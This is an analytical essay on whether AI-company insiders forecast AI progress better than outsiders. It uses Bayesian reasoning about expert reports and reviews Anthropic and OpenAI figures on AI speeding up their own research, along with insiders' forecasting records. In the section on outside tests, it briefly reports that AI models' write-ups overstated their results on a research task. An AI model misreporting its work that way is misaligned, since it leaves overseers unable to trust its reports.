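|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months ahead | 3 months | 13% | 17% |
| 12 months ahead | 6 months | 29% | 35% |
| 36 months ahead | 3 months | 4% | 8% |
| 36 months ahead | 6 months | 9% | 15% |

The insider's central forecast also moves, so the chance of an extreme outcome can change a lot even when the spread narrows only slightly. Suppose the index usually rises by one point a month but rose by six points instead of the expected three during the insider's three private months. If the insider knows the growth rate, the 36-month forecast rises from 36 points to 39, and the chance of a gain of at least 45 points rises from 7 per cent to 15. If the insider has to estimate the growth rate, each point above expectation adds about 1.85 points to the forecast, because it also suggests faster future growth. The central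 forecast then rises to about 41.5 points, and the chance of reaching 45 rises from 14 per cent to 33.

An insider can reasonably be twice as confident as an outsider that AI will pass some distant threshold and still be almost as unsure of where it will end up. But three months that good would come only about once in 24 quarters if growth had not changed. After a more ordinary quarter, the two forecasts would differ less.

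Real progress may not fit these assumptions. If good months come in runs, perhaps because researchers need a year to exploit a new method, an insider can learn more from recent months than the model implies. An insider can learn less if a good quarter merely brings forward gains that would have come in the next one. The model also assumes that the insider sees the whole field's progress early, while a real insider mostly sees one company's.

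### Evidence about whether the loop closes

The index model assumes that future progress will work much as past progress did. The dispute about self-improvement is largely over whether it will. Let H be the hypothesis that the loop closes, meaning that AI systems doing AI research will improve their successors enough to keep progress accelerating. An outsider gives H a probability of 20 per cent, which is odds of 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25. An insider with the same starting view then sees a private experimental result that is five times as probable if H is true as if it is false. This number is the likelihood ratio, and Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by it:

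new odds = 0.25 × 5 = 1.25, so the new probability = 1.25/2.25 ≈ 56 per cent.

This calculation does not include the length of the head start. A result the company never publishes could give its staff an advantage for years, even if every model reached the public within weeks.

The outsider, however, has only the insider's word. Roussos (2020), in *Expert deference as a belief revision schema*, describes the orthodox Bayesian way to handle an expert's report, which is to treat it as one more piece of evidence and ask how probable it was under each hypothesis. Suppose this insider would say that the loop will close with probability 0.9 if that is true, and 0.6 if it is false. The likelihood ratio of the assertion is 0.9/0.6, or 1.5:

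new odds = 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.375, so the new probability = 0.375/1.375 ≈ 27 per cent.

The difference between 56 and 27 per cent comes from the insider's readiness to make the claim without good evidence. Suppose the favourable result would turn up 79 per cent of the time if H were true and 16 per cent of the time if it were false, which keeps the ratio at about five. An insider who always made the claim after seeing that result, and slightly more than half the time without it, would make the claim with probability 0.9 if H were true and 0.6 if it were false. This insider's silence would be more informative than the claim. If the insider had a clear opportunity to make the claim and did not, the likelihood ratio would be 0.1/0.4, and the outsider's probability for H should fall from 20 per cent to about 6.

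Roussos objects to this method because it requires laypeople to have opinions about how probable every possible report is, and because it lets an uninformed starting view influence the answer. When an expert deserves trust, Roussos thinks laypeople should adopt the expert's probability directly and adjust their other beliefs to fit. An outsider who did this would go straight to 56 per cent.

But Roussos is discussing reports that raise no suspicion about the expert, and accepts that this kind of deference cannot resolve disagreements between experts. An outsider who deferred first to an insider at 56 per cent and then to an academic at 10 per cent would end up at 10 per cent, or at 56 per cent if the order were reversed. Since experts disagree about self-improvement, the longer calculation is the better guide, even with rough numbers.

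Insiders could make that calculation easier by giving a likelihood ratio for an unpublished result. As Roussos notes, experts can report more than a bare probability, including how strongly a piece of evidence favours a hypothesis. Outsiders could then combine the ratio with their own starting views without also adopting the insider's opinions about chip supply or regulation. The ratio would still depend on the insider's judgement. If a colleague judged the same result only twice as probable under H as under not-H, the outsider who relied on the colleague would arrive at 33 per cent.

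### Private facts that would make a difference

Much of what impresses people about an unreleased model has a likelihood ratio close to 1, meaning that it is about as likely whether or not the self-improvement loop is closing. Suppose the next model is much better at programming. If the chance of this was 95 per cent with a closing loop and 90 per cent without one, seeing it should raise a person's estimate that the loop is closing from 20 per cent to only about 21 per cent. The improvement could still matter a great deal for a forecast of next year's software tools.

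Measurements of the returns to added research effort would be much more useful. Chan and colleagues call these returns r, and a value above 1 means that automated research would accelerate. A company could estimate r by giving some projects far more AI researchers than others while holding the computing power for experiments fixed. It would be evidence against a self-improvement loop if ten times as many agents produced hardly any more useful findings because they were waiting for chips, and evidence for one if the findings kept increasing and the improvements also worked on larger models.

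The precision of the measurement matters as much as the result. Suppose, for simplicity, that r is 1.3 if the loop closes and 0.8 if it does not, and that a company's experiments give an estimate of 1.2. If the estimate has a standard error of 0.5, the likelihood ratio is about 1.35, and a 20 per cent forecast rises to 25 per cent. If the standard error is 0.2, the ratio is about 6.5 and the forecast rises to 62 per cent. An insider who quoted the 1.2 without its standard error would leave out most of what an outsider needed to know. Even a precise estimate would describe current models and methods, and the returns could fall as the easier discoveries ran out.

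Other records could also help to separate the hypotheses. They could show whether each generation of models shortened the work on the next by more than the previous generation had, and whether the stage of a project at which agents need researchers' help changes as the models improve. Records of failed attempts to let AI run a whole research programme would be especially valuable, since a company has little reason to publicise them.

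Access to unreleased models is therefore a better reason for outsiders to trust a company researcher's forecast of how good next year's models will be than a forecast of AI in 2030, unless the researcher has seen measurements like these.

### Why a thousand colleagues are not a thousand witnesses

The likelihood ratios of several insiders' assertions can be multiplied together only if the insiders' opinions are independent, given whether the hypothesis is true. If they were independent and each assertion had a likelihood ratio of 1.5, two insiders who agreed would move the outsider from 20 per cent to 36, and ten would move the outsider to 94. The 1,224 people who had signed the July statement by the day after its release would make the outsider virtually certain.

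Goldman shows what goes wrong without that independence. Let X be one expert's belief in H, and Y a second expert's. Together they have a likelihood ratio of

[P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)].

If the second expert is just as likely to echo the first when H is false as when it is true, the second fraction equals 1 and the extra opinion adds nothing. This holds whether the second expert echoes the first 80 per cent of the time or 40, so long as the percentage is the same in both cases.

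Most company researchers examine the data themselves rather than simply repeat their colleagues' views, but sharing the same data still limits how much weight their agreement deserves. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, prove that as a jury of competent people with shared evidence grows, the probability that its majority is right approaches the probability that the evidence isn't misleading. Suppose a company's internal results support the correct answer 80 per cent of the time, whichever answer that is. If staff read those results perfectly, their agreement has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.2, or 4, however many of them there are. It should move the outsider from 20 per cent to 50 per cent, and hiring more staff would not raise that figure.

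In *When experts disagree*, David Coady argues against Goldman that opinions which are not independent can sometimes add weight, and that Goldman's formal proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. Goldman himself accepts that a second opinion adds some weight if its holder examined the first expert's reasons and would have disagreed if they had found a flaw. Colleagues who try hard to break a result can catch a programming error or a badly designed test. They are less likely to discover that a real gain on small models will vanish on large ones, because none of them has data from a model large enough to show it.

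Agreement between companies is stronger evidence than agreement within one, since each company trains its own models and runs its own experiments. If four companies each supplied an independent assertion with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, the combined ratio would be about 5, and the outsider's probability would rise to 56 per cent. The true figure is probably lower, because researchers move between companies, read the same papers and use similar methods, so a mistake at one company may be a mistake at all of them.

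Goldman points out that a smaller group can outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable and more independent of each other, which affects how outsiders should compare insiders with sceptics. An economist who studies production bottlenecks and a historian of earlier technologies draw on evidence from outside AI companies, so their two opinions could reasonably count for more than another hundred from researchers who watched the same training run.

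### If progress is accelerating

An insider could object, with some justification, that the 36-month example treats all months alike. If progress is speeding up, three months at the frontier may now bring as much news as a year used to. But acceleration does not make a head start more valuable for every forecast.

Acceleration can make a head start less useful for forecasting where AI will be on a fixed date. If the variance of the monthly shocks doubles every year, the first three months account for less than 3 per cent of the variance in a 36-month forecast, because the larger shocks come later. A three-month head start then narrows the forecast's spread by little more than 1 per cent, compared with 4 per cent when the shocks stay the same size.

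A head start becomes more useful for predicting when AI will reach a given level if progress speeds up. If progress becomes three times as fast, a level that once seemed 36 months away may be only 12 months away. A three-month head start then covers a quarter of that time and narrows the spread of the forecast by about 13 per cent.

The objection is strongest when the question is whether an acceleration has begun. Return to the index that normally rises by one point a month, with shocks that have a standard deviation of one point. An outsider gives a 20 per cent chance that growth has just doubled to two points a month, and otherwise expects it to stay the same. The insider then sees a rise of six points in three months. That is exactly what doubled growth would produce on average, and three points more than unchanged growth would. The likelihood ratio is

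exp(3²/(2 × 3)) = exp(1.5) ≈ 4.5,

which is enough to raise 20 per cent to 53. Six months of growth at the doubled rate would raise it to 83. So the same private quarter that barely narrowed the spread in the earlier example can more than double the probability of an acceleration, provided the forecaster had considered one possible beforehand.

Faster growth does not by itself show that AI self-improvement has become self-sustaining. A company might gain six points in a quarter because its AI systems had begun to improve its research, a new data centre had opened, or its staff had one very good idea that they could not repeat. Insiders who see only the rising index can't tell which of these caused the gain. They would also need to know how much of the gain came from AI's contribution to the research, and whether that contribution was growing.

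## Do companies' internal figures show that AI is speeding up AI research?

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published internal figures on how AI contributes to their research. A forecaster would most like to know the research speedup, which is how much faster AI research progresses with AI help than without it. Neither company can observe this directly, because it can't see how fast its research would have gone without AI. They count things that are easier to observe, such as lines of code, and ask models or staff to judge the rest. Anyone who uses these figures to forecast self-improvement must infer first that higher output means faster research, and then that faster research will keep accelerating.

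### Code, agent hours and experiments

Anthropic's two best-known figures measure the amount of code produced. Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the lines that staff merged into the company's main codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the company merged eight times as much code per engineer per day as it had in 2024. Anthropic considers the 80 per cent figure conservative because its records miss some of Claude's work and automatic tools rather than people wrote some of the remaining code.

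Claude's share of the code is a poor measure of how much human work it has replaced. An engineer who merged 100 lines a day in 2024 might now merge 800, with Claude writing 640 of them. The other 160 would still be more than the engineer's entire earlier output. Some of those 160 would be Claude's unrecorded work or the output of automatic tools, so the published data aren't enough to tell whether people write less code than before. In principle, Claude could have reached 80 per cent just by adding code that nobody would otherwise have written.

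Anthropic says the eightfold rise in lines of code is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity and not quality. The company describes the rise as that of its "typical engineer", but according to a METR researcher who analysed the figure in July, it is a mean (Kwa, 2026). A few people running many agents could therefore account for much of the rise.

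By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 "agent-workdays" for every workday of human labour. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so this comes to about 25 hours per human workday, or roughly one agent per person running around the clock. The figure measures running time, not output, although *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026), in Fortune, described it as "more than three days of research output" for each day that people work. An agent that spends eight hours on a dead end adds as much to the total as one that spends them finding a better training method, and a slow agent adds more than a fast one that does the same job.

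The company also reports that its median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day, at the prices outside customers pay, and that a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. "Researcher" means anyone in the research organisation, including managers and people who build infrastructure. Such heavy use suggests that staff find agents helpful, but it is a poor measure of how helpful, especially as staff don't pay for it themselves.

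The number of experiments is a closer measure of research progress than the amount of code or running time. In August, the number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. But OpenAI notes that its computing power has also grown a great deal since 2025. A researcher with twice as much hardware might run twice as many experiments without any help from agents.

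OpenAI's measurement of internal support requests is less dramatic than some of its others but more persuasive. Researchers now post fewer requests in a main internal channel for technical support, and one team has stopped holding its help sessions. OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where these questions are now being asked. Agents seem to have removed a source of delay, though the company doesn't say how much research time this saves.

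### Tasks graded by a model

Anthropic and OpenAI both use AI to judge whether their agents succeed. At Anthropic, a copy of Claude classifies a coding session as successful if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. The success rate on the most open-ended tasks rose from 26 per cent to 76 per cent in the six months to May 2026. At OpenAI, success rates also generally rose between January and July on tasks where an automated classifier could establish the outcome.

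Better models can cause such a rise, but staff also learn which jobs to hand over and how to describe them, which would improve the success rate even if the model stayed the same. If people respond to a better model by giving it harder work, however, the success rate will understate the model's improvement. OpenAI's exclusion of uncertain outcomes may also favour tasks with clear answers, which agents tend to handle best.

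Over six months, people still intervened at least once in more than half of the successful OpenAI tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. The company does not report how long the interventions took, so it is unclear how much time researchers saved. A researcher who only had to type one sentence would save nearly all of a six-hour task, but one who spent the afternoon finding the agent's mistake would save very little.

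OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of work and found that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. But planning would have a small share even if agents' advice were influential, because deciding to abandon a project may take a paragraph, while carrying one out may take thousands of lines of code. OpenAI's statement that people still set its research priorities is better evidence that agents don't set them.

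Anthropic announced in September that Claude was "leading" 26 per cent of its model research and development. The Associated Press explained that the company meant Claude could complete most of a given task from a high-level prompt under human supervision, so a person still has to choose the task.

Anthropic tried to test one skill most directly, which was choosing what to do next. It took 129 points in real research sessions where a researcher had started an unproductive detour, showed various models the work so far, and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, compared each model's suggestion with what the researcher had done. Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51 per cent of the comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64 per cent in April 2026.

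Anthropic warns that the comparison was not like-for-like, because it deliberately chose moments when the human decision could have been better. The judge could also see the results of the researcher's choice, but nobody had tried the model's suggestion, so its flaws may have gone unnoticed. As a check, Anthropic ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time.

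Suppose a model won 64 per cent of the time at weak moments and 20 per cent at strong ones, and that weak moments made up a share f of all decisions. Its overall rate would be

0.64f + 0.20(1 − f),

which exceeds one half only if f is above about 68 per cent. It would be a better guide than the researcher only if researchers went wrong about two-thirds of the time. The model could still be valuable as a second opinion, but researchers would need some way of telling when to take its advice.

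The improvement from 51 to 64 per cent is more informative than either figure alone, because both models were tested on the same biased selection of moments. With 129 moments, each percentage has a standard error of about four points, so Claude's judgement has probably improved, but by an uncertain amount.

### Experiments with a clear score

Some of the companies' evidence comes from measurements rather than a judge's opinion. Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. In May 2025 Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average, and by April 2026 Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

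A job that originally took 52 minutes would take 13 after the human's work and one after Claude's. This is strong evidence that Claude has become superhuman at a narrow but useful kind of work. It does not mean that Anthropic can train its models 52 times as fast. The company cautions that the speedup depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is. Engineers have presumably already removed the most obvious waste from the code that trains Anthropic's largest models, so Claude would have less room to improve it.

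In another experiment, Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents more freedom, asking them to find out how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. A score of zero meant matching the weak supervisor's own performance, and 100 per cent meant matching the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23 per cent in roughly a week. The agents reached 97 per cent after 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment themselves, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The agents also had ten times as many hours, if the two researchers worked 40-hour weeks, and the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

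Outside researchers have had less impressive results. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew about the method. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who did the original work rejected both results.

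Both tests used released models, so an insider could fairly object that a company's newest model might do better. AI companies could check this using their unpublished discoveries. A company could give a new model everything its researchers knew just before they made one of these discoveries, then see whether the model makes it too. Outsiders have trouble running this test on the latest models, as Epoch AI found, because models soon learn methods that have been published. Neither *When AI builds itself* nor *Research acceleration* includes such a test.

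Anthropic's experiment and the outsiders' probably got different results partly because their tasks differed. Agents do best when they can try something, get a score and try again. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, the result also had to convince experienced researchers, which is closer to what a company needs before it tries a new idea in a large training run.

### Staff estimates and outside trials

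In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees across its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI, on the kinds of projects they would have been doing anyway. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower, partly because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question. The company still finds it plausible that a significant fraction of its technical staff do their core work several times faster with AI.

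People can be badly wrong about how much AI speeds up their work. In early 2025 METR ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, who listed the tasks they planned to do. METR then randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task. The developers thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, but their tasks took 19 per cent longer with it.

If Anthropic's staff misjudged their speed by the same ratio, roughly 1.5, their estimate would fall from 4 to about 2.7. But there is no particular reason to expect the same ratio. Anthropic's employees have far more practice with AI, and their tools are much better than those of early 2025.

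METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, including ten from the first. It published the results in February (METR, 2026) as changes in the time a task takes, so a negative number means AI saved time.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Equivalent speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 times |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 times |
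| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 times |

Both of the later intervals include zero, so the raw results are compatible with AI making no difference. But METR thinks these results probably understate the benefit, because the developers who expected the most from AI were the least willing to work without it. Some refused to take part, and between 30 and 50 per cent of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to record how long each task took.

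The second trial therefore can't refute the fourfold estimate from Anthropic's staff, and METR believes developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier. As AI becomes more useful, fewer developers are willing to work without it, which makes a fair comparison group harder to find.

In a survey published in May 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI, and separately how much more useful their work had become. The median answer was 3 times for speed but only 1.4 to 2 times for value, depending on the wording. The two measures can differ because a person who does a task ten times as fast with AI gains little if the task hardly mattered.

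In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of software errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic says this work "simply wouldn't have happened otherwise", so the company gained the value of the fixes, which nobody has estimated, rather than saving four years of labour.

The survey had weaknesses too. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed responded, and even careful questions about value require respondents to imagine their work without AI. METR examined seven people who had reported at least tenfold gains on two or more value questions. It could inspect public results from two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains. METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew about the earlier trial.

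METR suggests that AI companies ask managers or productivity researchers about the value of their colleagues' work, rather than asking individuals about their own. In a review that same month, METR (2026) had judged that an earlier Anthropic staff survey provided little evidence about risk because of its sample size, framing and other problems. The March poll was larger, but some respondents could still have taken "output" to mean speed and others value.

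### From more code to faster research

Speeding up one part of a process helps the whole process by less. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If a share p of the work becomes s times as fast and the rest does not change, then

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

A ten-day research project might involve three days of writing code, three of deciding what to test and interpreting the results, and four of waiting for computers to run the experiments. If AI makes the coding eight times as fast, those three days of coding shrink to about 0.4 and the project takes 7.4 days, which makes it about 1.4 times as fast overall. Even if coding took no time, the project would still take seven days, four of them spent waiting for experiments.

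Anthropic's staff now produce so much code that human review has become a bottleneck. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time, and says that the overall pace of progress probably won't match its figures for code and experiments.

But Amdahl's law does not by itself explain why Anthropic's engineers merge eight times as much code. In the ten-day example, the researcher finishes 1.4 times as many projects and so writes only 1.4 times as much code. To reach eight times as much, each project would have to contain almost six times as much code as before. The extra code could be useful if researchers now build thorough tests or try many versions of an idea where they used to try one, but it could also be padding. Any estimate of the research speedup depends on which is closer to the truth.

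Kwa starts from the assumption that researchers divide their time so as to make the most progress, in which case they would not write so much code unless it was useful. He uses a standard economic formula in which research depends on both code and other work. If M is the increase in code and β is the share of working time that researchers spent coding before AI, then

researcher speedup = M^β.

With M = 8 and β = 0.5, this gives √8, or about 2.8. Kwa also tried a wide range of assumptions about how easily extra code can make up for a shortage of other work, and the answer stayed between about 2.75 and 2.9.

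That is the speedup in what researchers contribute, and research also needs computing power. Kwa cites a rough formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

overall speedup = (researcher speedup)^0.55 × (growth in computing power)^0.45.

To isolate the effect of AI help, hold computing power constant. The researchers' 2.8 then becomes an overall speedup of about 1.8.

The estimated speedup is smaller if the extra code is worth less than the old code. AI often writes more lines to do the same thing. In METR's first trial, developers' code was an estimated 1.83 times as long when they could use AI, with a range of 1.22 to 2.57. Dividing Anthropic's eightfold increase by 1.83 leaves an increase of about 4.4 times, which lowers the overall speedup to 1.5. If half of the remaining code had no research value, the speedup would be about 1.2.

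Kwa doubts that long-winded code explains most of the increase, because output per person rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 8 times in the second quarter of 2026, and AI was already writing most of the code at the start of that period. His calculation also leaves out any help AI gives with work other than coding. He estimates a researcher speedup of about 2.5, which the same formula converts to an overall speedup of 1.7. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions. Their caution seems justified, since the formula depends on researchers not writing code merely because it has become easy or fun. Code counts alone therefore support a speedup, but they don't show whether it is modest or close to a doubling.

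Anthropic has also estimated how much AI speeds up its overall progress. In April it judged that AI's contribution was "well short of" a sustained doubling of its pace of progress, and that the acceleration was mostly in engineering rather than research judgement. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic publicly described the speedup as significant but still short of a doubling. By early November, in a filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic warned that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is roughly a doubling that AI could plausibly have caused.

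These are still a company's judgements about itself, but outside evidence now supports the same conclusion. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR examined unpublished data inside Anthropic and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI.

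It is therefore reasonable to infer that AI is substantially speeding up research at Anthropic, at least where success is easy to measure. Based on OpenAI's published figures, a speedup is likely there too, but the figures aren't enough to estimate its size.

### From faster research to self-improvement

A company can truthfully report that AI has doubled its research speed whether or not it has entered a self-improvement loop. Suppose AI has cut the time needed to develop a new generation of models from 12 months to six, and each generation takes 1.5 times as much research as the one before because the easier discoveries have already been made. If each new generation makes research 1.3 times as fast as the last one did, the next two will take 6.9 and 8.0 months, so progress will slow down. If each makes research 1.7 times as fast, the next two will take 5.3 and 4.7 months, so progress will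 accelerate.

Anthropic argues that even if Claude never learns to choose good research directions, a conservative reading of the company's evidence "still implies compounding acceleration". In its view, most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and Claude is good at this kind of work. If choosing directions is only a small part of the job, each person can steer far more research than before.

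This is better evidence for a large speedup than for a compounding one. Suppose choosing directions takes 5 per cent of the work and people can't do it any faster. By Amdahl's law, automating everything else could make research at most 20 times as fast. That would transform the field and might look like an intelligence explosion at first, but the acceleration would stop once human decisions became the bottleneck. For it to continue, AI would have to take over those decisions too or make people much faster at them. In the next-step test, the most relevant evidence Anthropic has published on this, the models usually did worse than researchers who were already on the right track.

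The trend in Anthropic's code also suggests that AI's contribution grew over about half a year as better models arrived. If Kwa's formulas are roughly right, the company's successive increases of 2.5, 5.8 and 8 times correspond to overall speedups of about 1.3, 1.6 and 1.8. A self-improvement loop would produce growth like this, but so would giving agents more computing power or staff learning to use them, and the gains from learning eventually run out.

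More computing power also speeds up research without any contribution from AI. Kwa estimates that computing power triples each year, which in Greenblatt's formula multiplies research progress by 3^0.45, or about 1.6, annually. A company could therefore improve its models at an increasing rate for several years while AI's share of the contribution stayed the same. This makes OpenAI's rising count of experiments especially hard to interpret.

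In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was giving a personal view, pointed out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The published figures are good evidence for the acceleration, but they don't show whether it will compound. Code counts, agent hours and staff estimates would have risen in much the same way over the past year whether the gains were about to compound or level off.

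## Have insiders predicted AI progress better than outsiders?

Goldman suggested that a track record may be a layperson's best evidence for choosing between experts. Insiders have made public forecasts about AI for years, but it is hard to compare their record fairly with outsiders'. Both groups would need to answer the same questions at about the same time, with deadlines and a clear rule for deciding who was right. Scorers would also have to count every answer, because it is easy to pick flattering or embarrassing examples. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, recorded in March 2025, Amodei recalled that in 2019 he and others had expected AI models to earn billions of dollars and help people write code within five years. They were right. A sceptic could cite the assurances about scaling that companies dropped in 2024.

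The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which is the squared gap between a forecaster's probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), averaged over all questions. Lower scores are better. If it rains, someone who gave rain an 80 per cent chance scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04, and someone who gave it a 20 per cent chance scores 0.64.

*Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, contains forecasts that anyone could score. For each of five kinds of task, such as mathematics and playing games, it gives AI about an 80 per cent chance of doing one thing by the end of the year and about a 20 per cent chance of doing a harder one. Company leaders seldom forecast like this. They say in interviews what they expect or what may happen, and someone else has to turn their words into numbers.

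Nobody seems to have published a comparison that meets all these conditions. The closest is Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, which checks several groups' forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were mostly the only group to overestimate it, and only slightly. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they said would happen in six months took six to 18 months.

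This is evidence in the insiders' favour, since the company leaders' forecasts from early 2025 proved more accurate than the superforecasters'. But it covers a single period in which AI advanced unusually fast, and anyone who always expects rapid progress will do well in such a period, with or without access to unreleased models.

### "90 percent of the code"

Amodei made the best-known insider forecast at the same event in March 2025. He described a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" and said, "I think we'll be there in three to six months". He added that in twelve months AI "may" be writing essentially all of it. People often leave out the "may" when they quote the twelve-month forecast.

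Amodei didn't say whose code he meant. If he meant the whole software industry, he was clearly wrong about the date, as ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* concluded later that year. The Information asked Anthropic's chatbot to grade the forecast after six months, and the chatbot gave it an F.

Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* tested the more charitable reading, that he meant code at Anthropic. A little over seven months after the forecast, AI was writing about half of the lines that Anthropic's staff merged into shared code, though a minority of teams had reached 90 per cent. Counting all useful code, including scripts that someone ran once and threw away, would have brought AI's share across the company closer to 90 than 50 per cent, but few people would understand "the code" that way.

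The forecast was therefore right about the direction but wrong about the date. Redwood guessed that the true figure would be nine to 15 months. In May 2026, 14 months after the forecast, Anthropic put Claude's share of merged code at more than 80 per cent. In March 2026 a commentator who had saved the prediction for a year, expecting to laugh at it, wrote in Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) that AI might well be generating 90 per cent of all new lines of code, though this was an impression rather than a measurement.

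On a single question with an early deadline, an outsider can score better than an insider and still have a worse picture of the future. Redwood reads Amodei's forecast as about a 65 per cent chance of success within six months, which gives a Brier score of 0.65², or 0.42. A sceptic who gave it a 5 per cent chance would have scored 0.0025, even if they thought AI would need another twenty years. A fair test would compare their probabilities for several dates.

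Redwood's author had expected the forecast to fail, and estimated that their own full set of probabilities would have beaten Amodei's by "a little over 1 bit". A one-bit advantage means giving twice as much probability to what actually happened. For example, if Amodei gave the forecast a 35 per cent chance of failing, Redwood's author would have given it slightly more than 70 per cent. This modest advantage depends on guesses about what probabilities both people would have given.

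Amodei's later statements are more damaging. In September 2025 he put the share at Anthropic at "70, 80, 90%". In October he told Marc Benioff, who runs the software company Salesforce, that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then added that this applied to many teams and "not uniformly". He was now describing his own company rather than making a prediction, and he had better access to it than almost anyone, yet an outsider who had talked to Anthropic's employees had a more accurate figure. Redwood concluded that people should put little trust in his unprepared remarks, though it still believed the specific, precise claims in Anthropic's official documents.

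### "Powerful AI" by early 2027

It is too early to judge Anthropic's most ambitious forecast. In March 2025 the company wrote on its website, "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". These systems would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and use any interface available to a person working at a computer. They would work through complex tasks for hours, days or weeks, and operate laboratory equipment and robots through digital connections.

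The website was summarising a formal submission to the White House, in which Anthropic (2025) wrote more cautiously that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". The website's summary presented the earliest plausible date as the expected one and left out most of 2027. At the Council on Foreign Relations the same month, Amodei gave a third forecast of two, three or "maybe four years", with 70 or 80 per cent confidence. That range extends to early 2029. An outsider who wanted to defer to Anthropic in March 2025 would have had to choose between these three forecasts.

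Redwood Research's *What’s up with Anthropic predicting* noted that Anthropic appeared to be the only AI company with an official date for AI this capable, and that its co-founder Jack Clark had confirmed something similar in September 2025. The date has since moved later, or at least become less specific. In January 2026 Amodei wrote, in an essay quoted by Axios, that AI more capable than everyone might be only one to two years away. In June he wrote that powerful AI was likely if scaling laws held for "only a year or two longer", which suggests a date between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

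As of December 2026, the window in Anthropic's original forecast has a few months left. Unreleased models have met the Nobel standard in parts of mathematics. Their public record is weaker in research where results have no clear score, and Mills reported in late November that companies' internal models had not yet surpassed people in virtually every field. Anthropic never specified a test or who would judge the result, so even in April 2027 people may disagree about whether its forecast was right.

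Todd's rule of thumb is that developments take one to three times as long as company leaders forecast. In March 2025, early 2027 was about 24 months away, so the rule roughly implies that powerful AI would arrive between early 2027 and early 2031. Applying the rule here is a stretch because it is based on much shorter forecasts, but even the later date is earlier than most outside experts expected at the time.

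In a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei said progress had gone roughly as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two here and there", though he wasn't sure he would have predicted "the specific direction of code". An error of that size is small in a forecast made a decade ahead, but it is as long as the whole forecast when someone predicts powerful AI in a year or two.

### The automated research intern

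In October 2025 Altman set two deadlines for OpenAI: an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and a fully fledged AI researcher by March 2028. On 6 September 2026 OpenAI said it had met the first deadline, "according to our measurements".

OpenAI defined the goal, collected the data and announced the result. Its definition covers well-defined tasks done under human direction, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days. Six months before the deadline, the website AI Productivity had described the goal, in its own words, as a system that could run experiments autonomously and make small scientific discoveries, so an informed reader could have expected something harder. OpenAI's announcement gives a rate of human intervention for successful tasks of four to eight hours, but none for the multi-day tasks in its definition.

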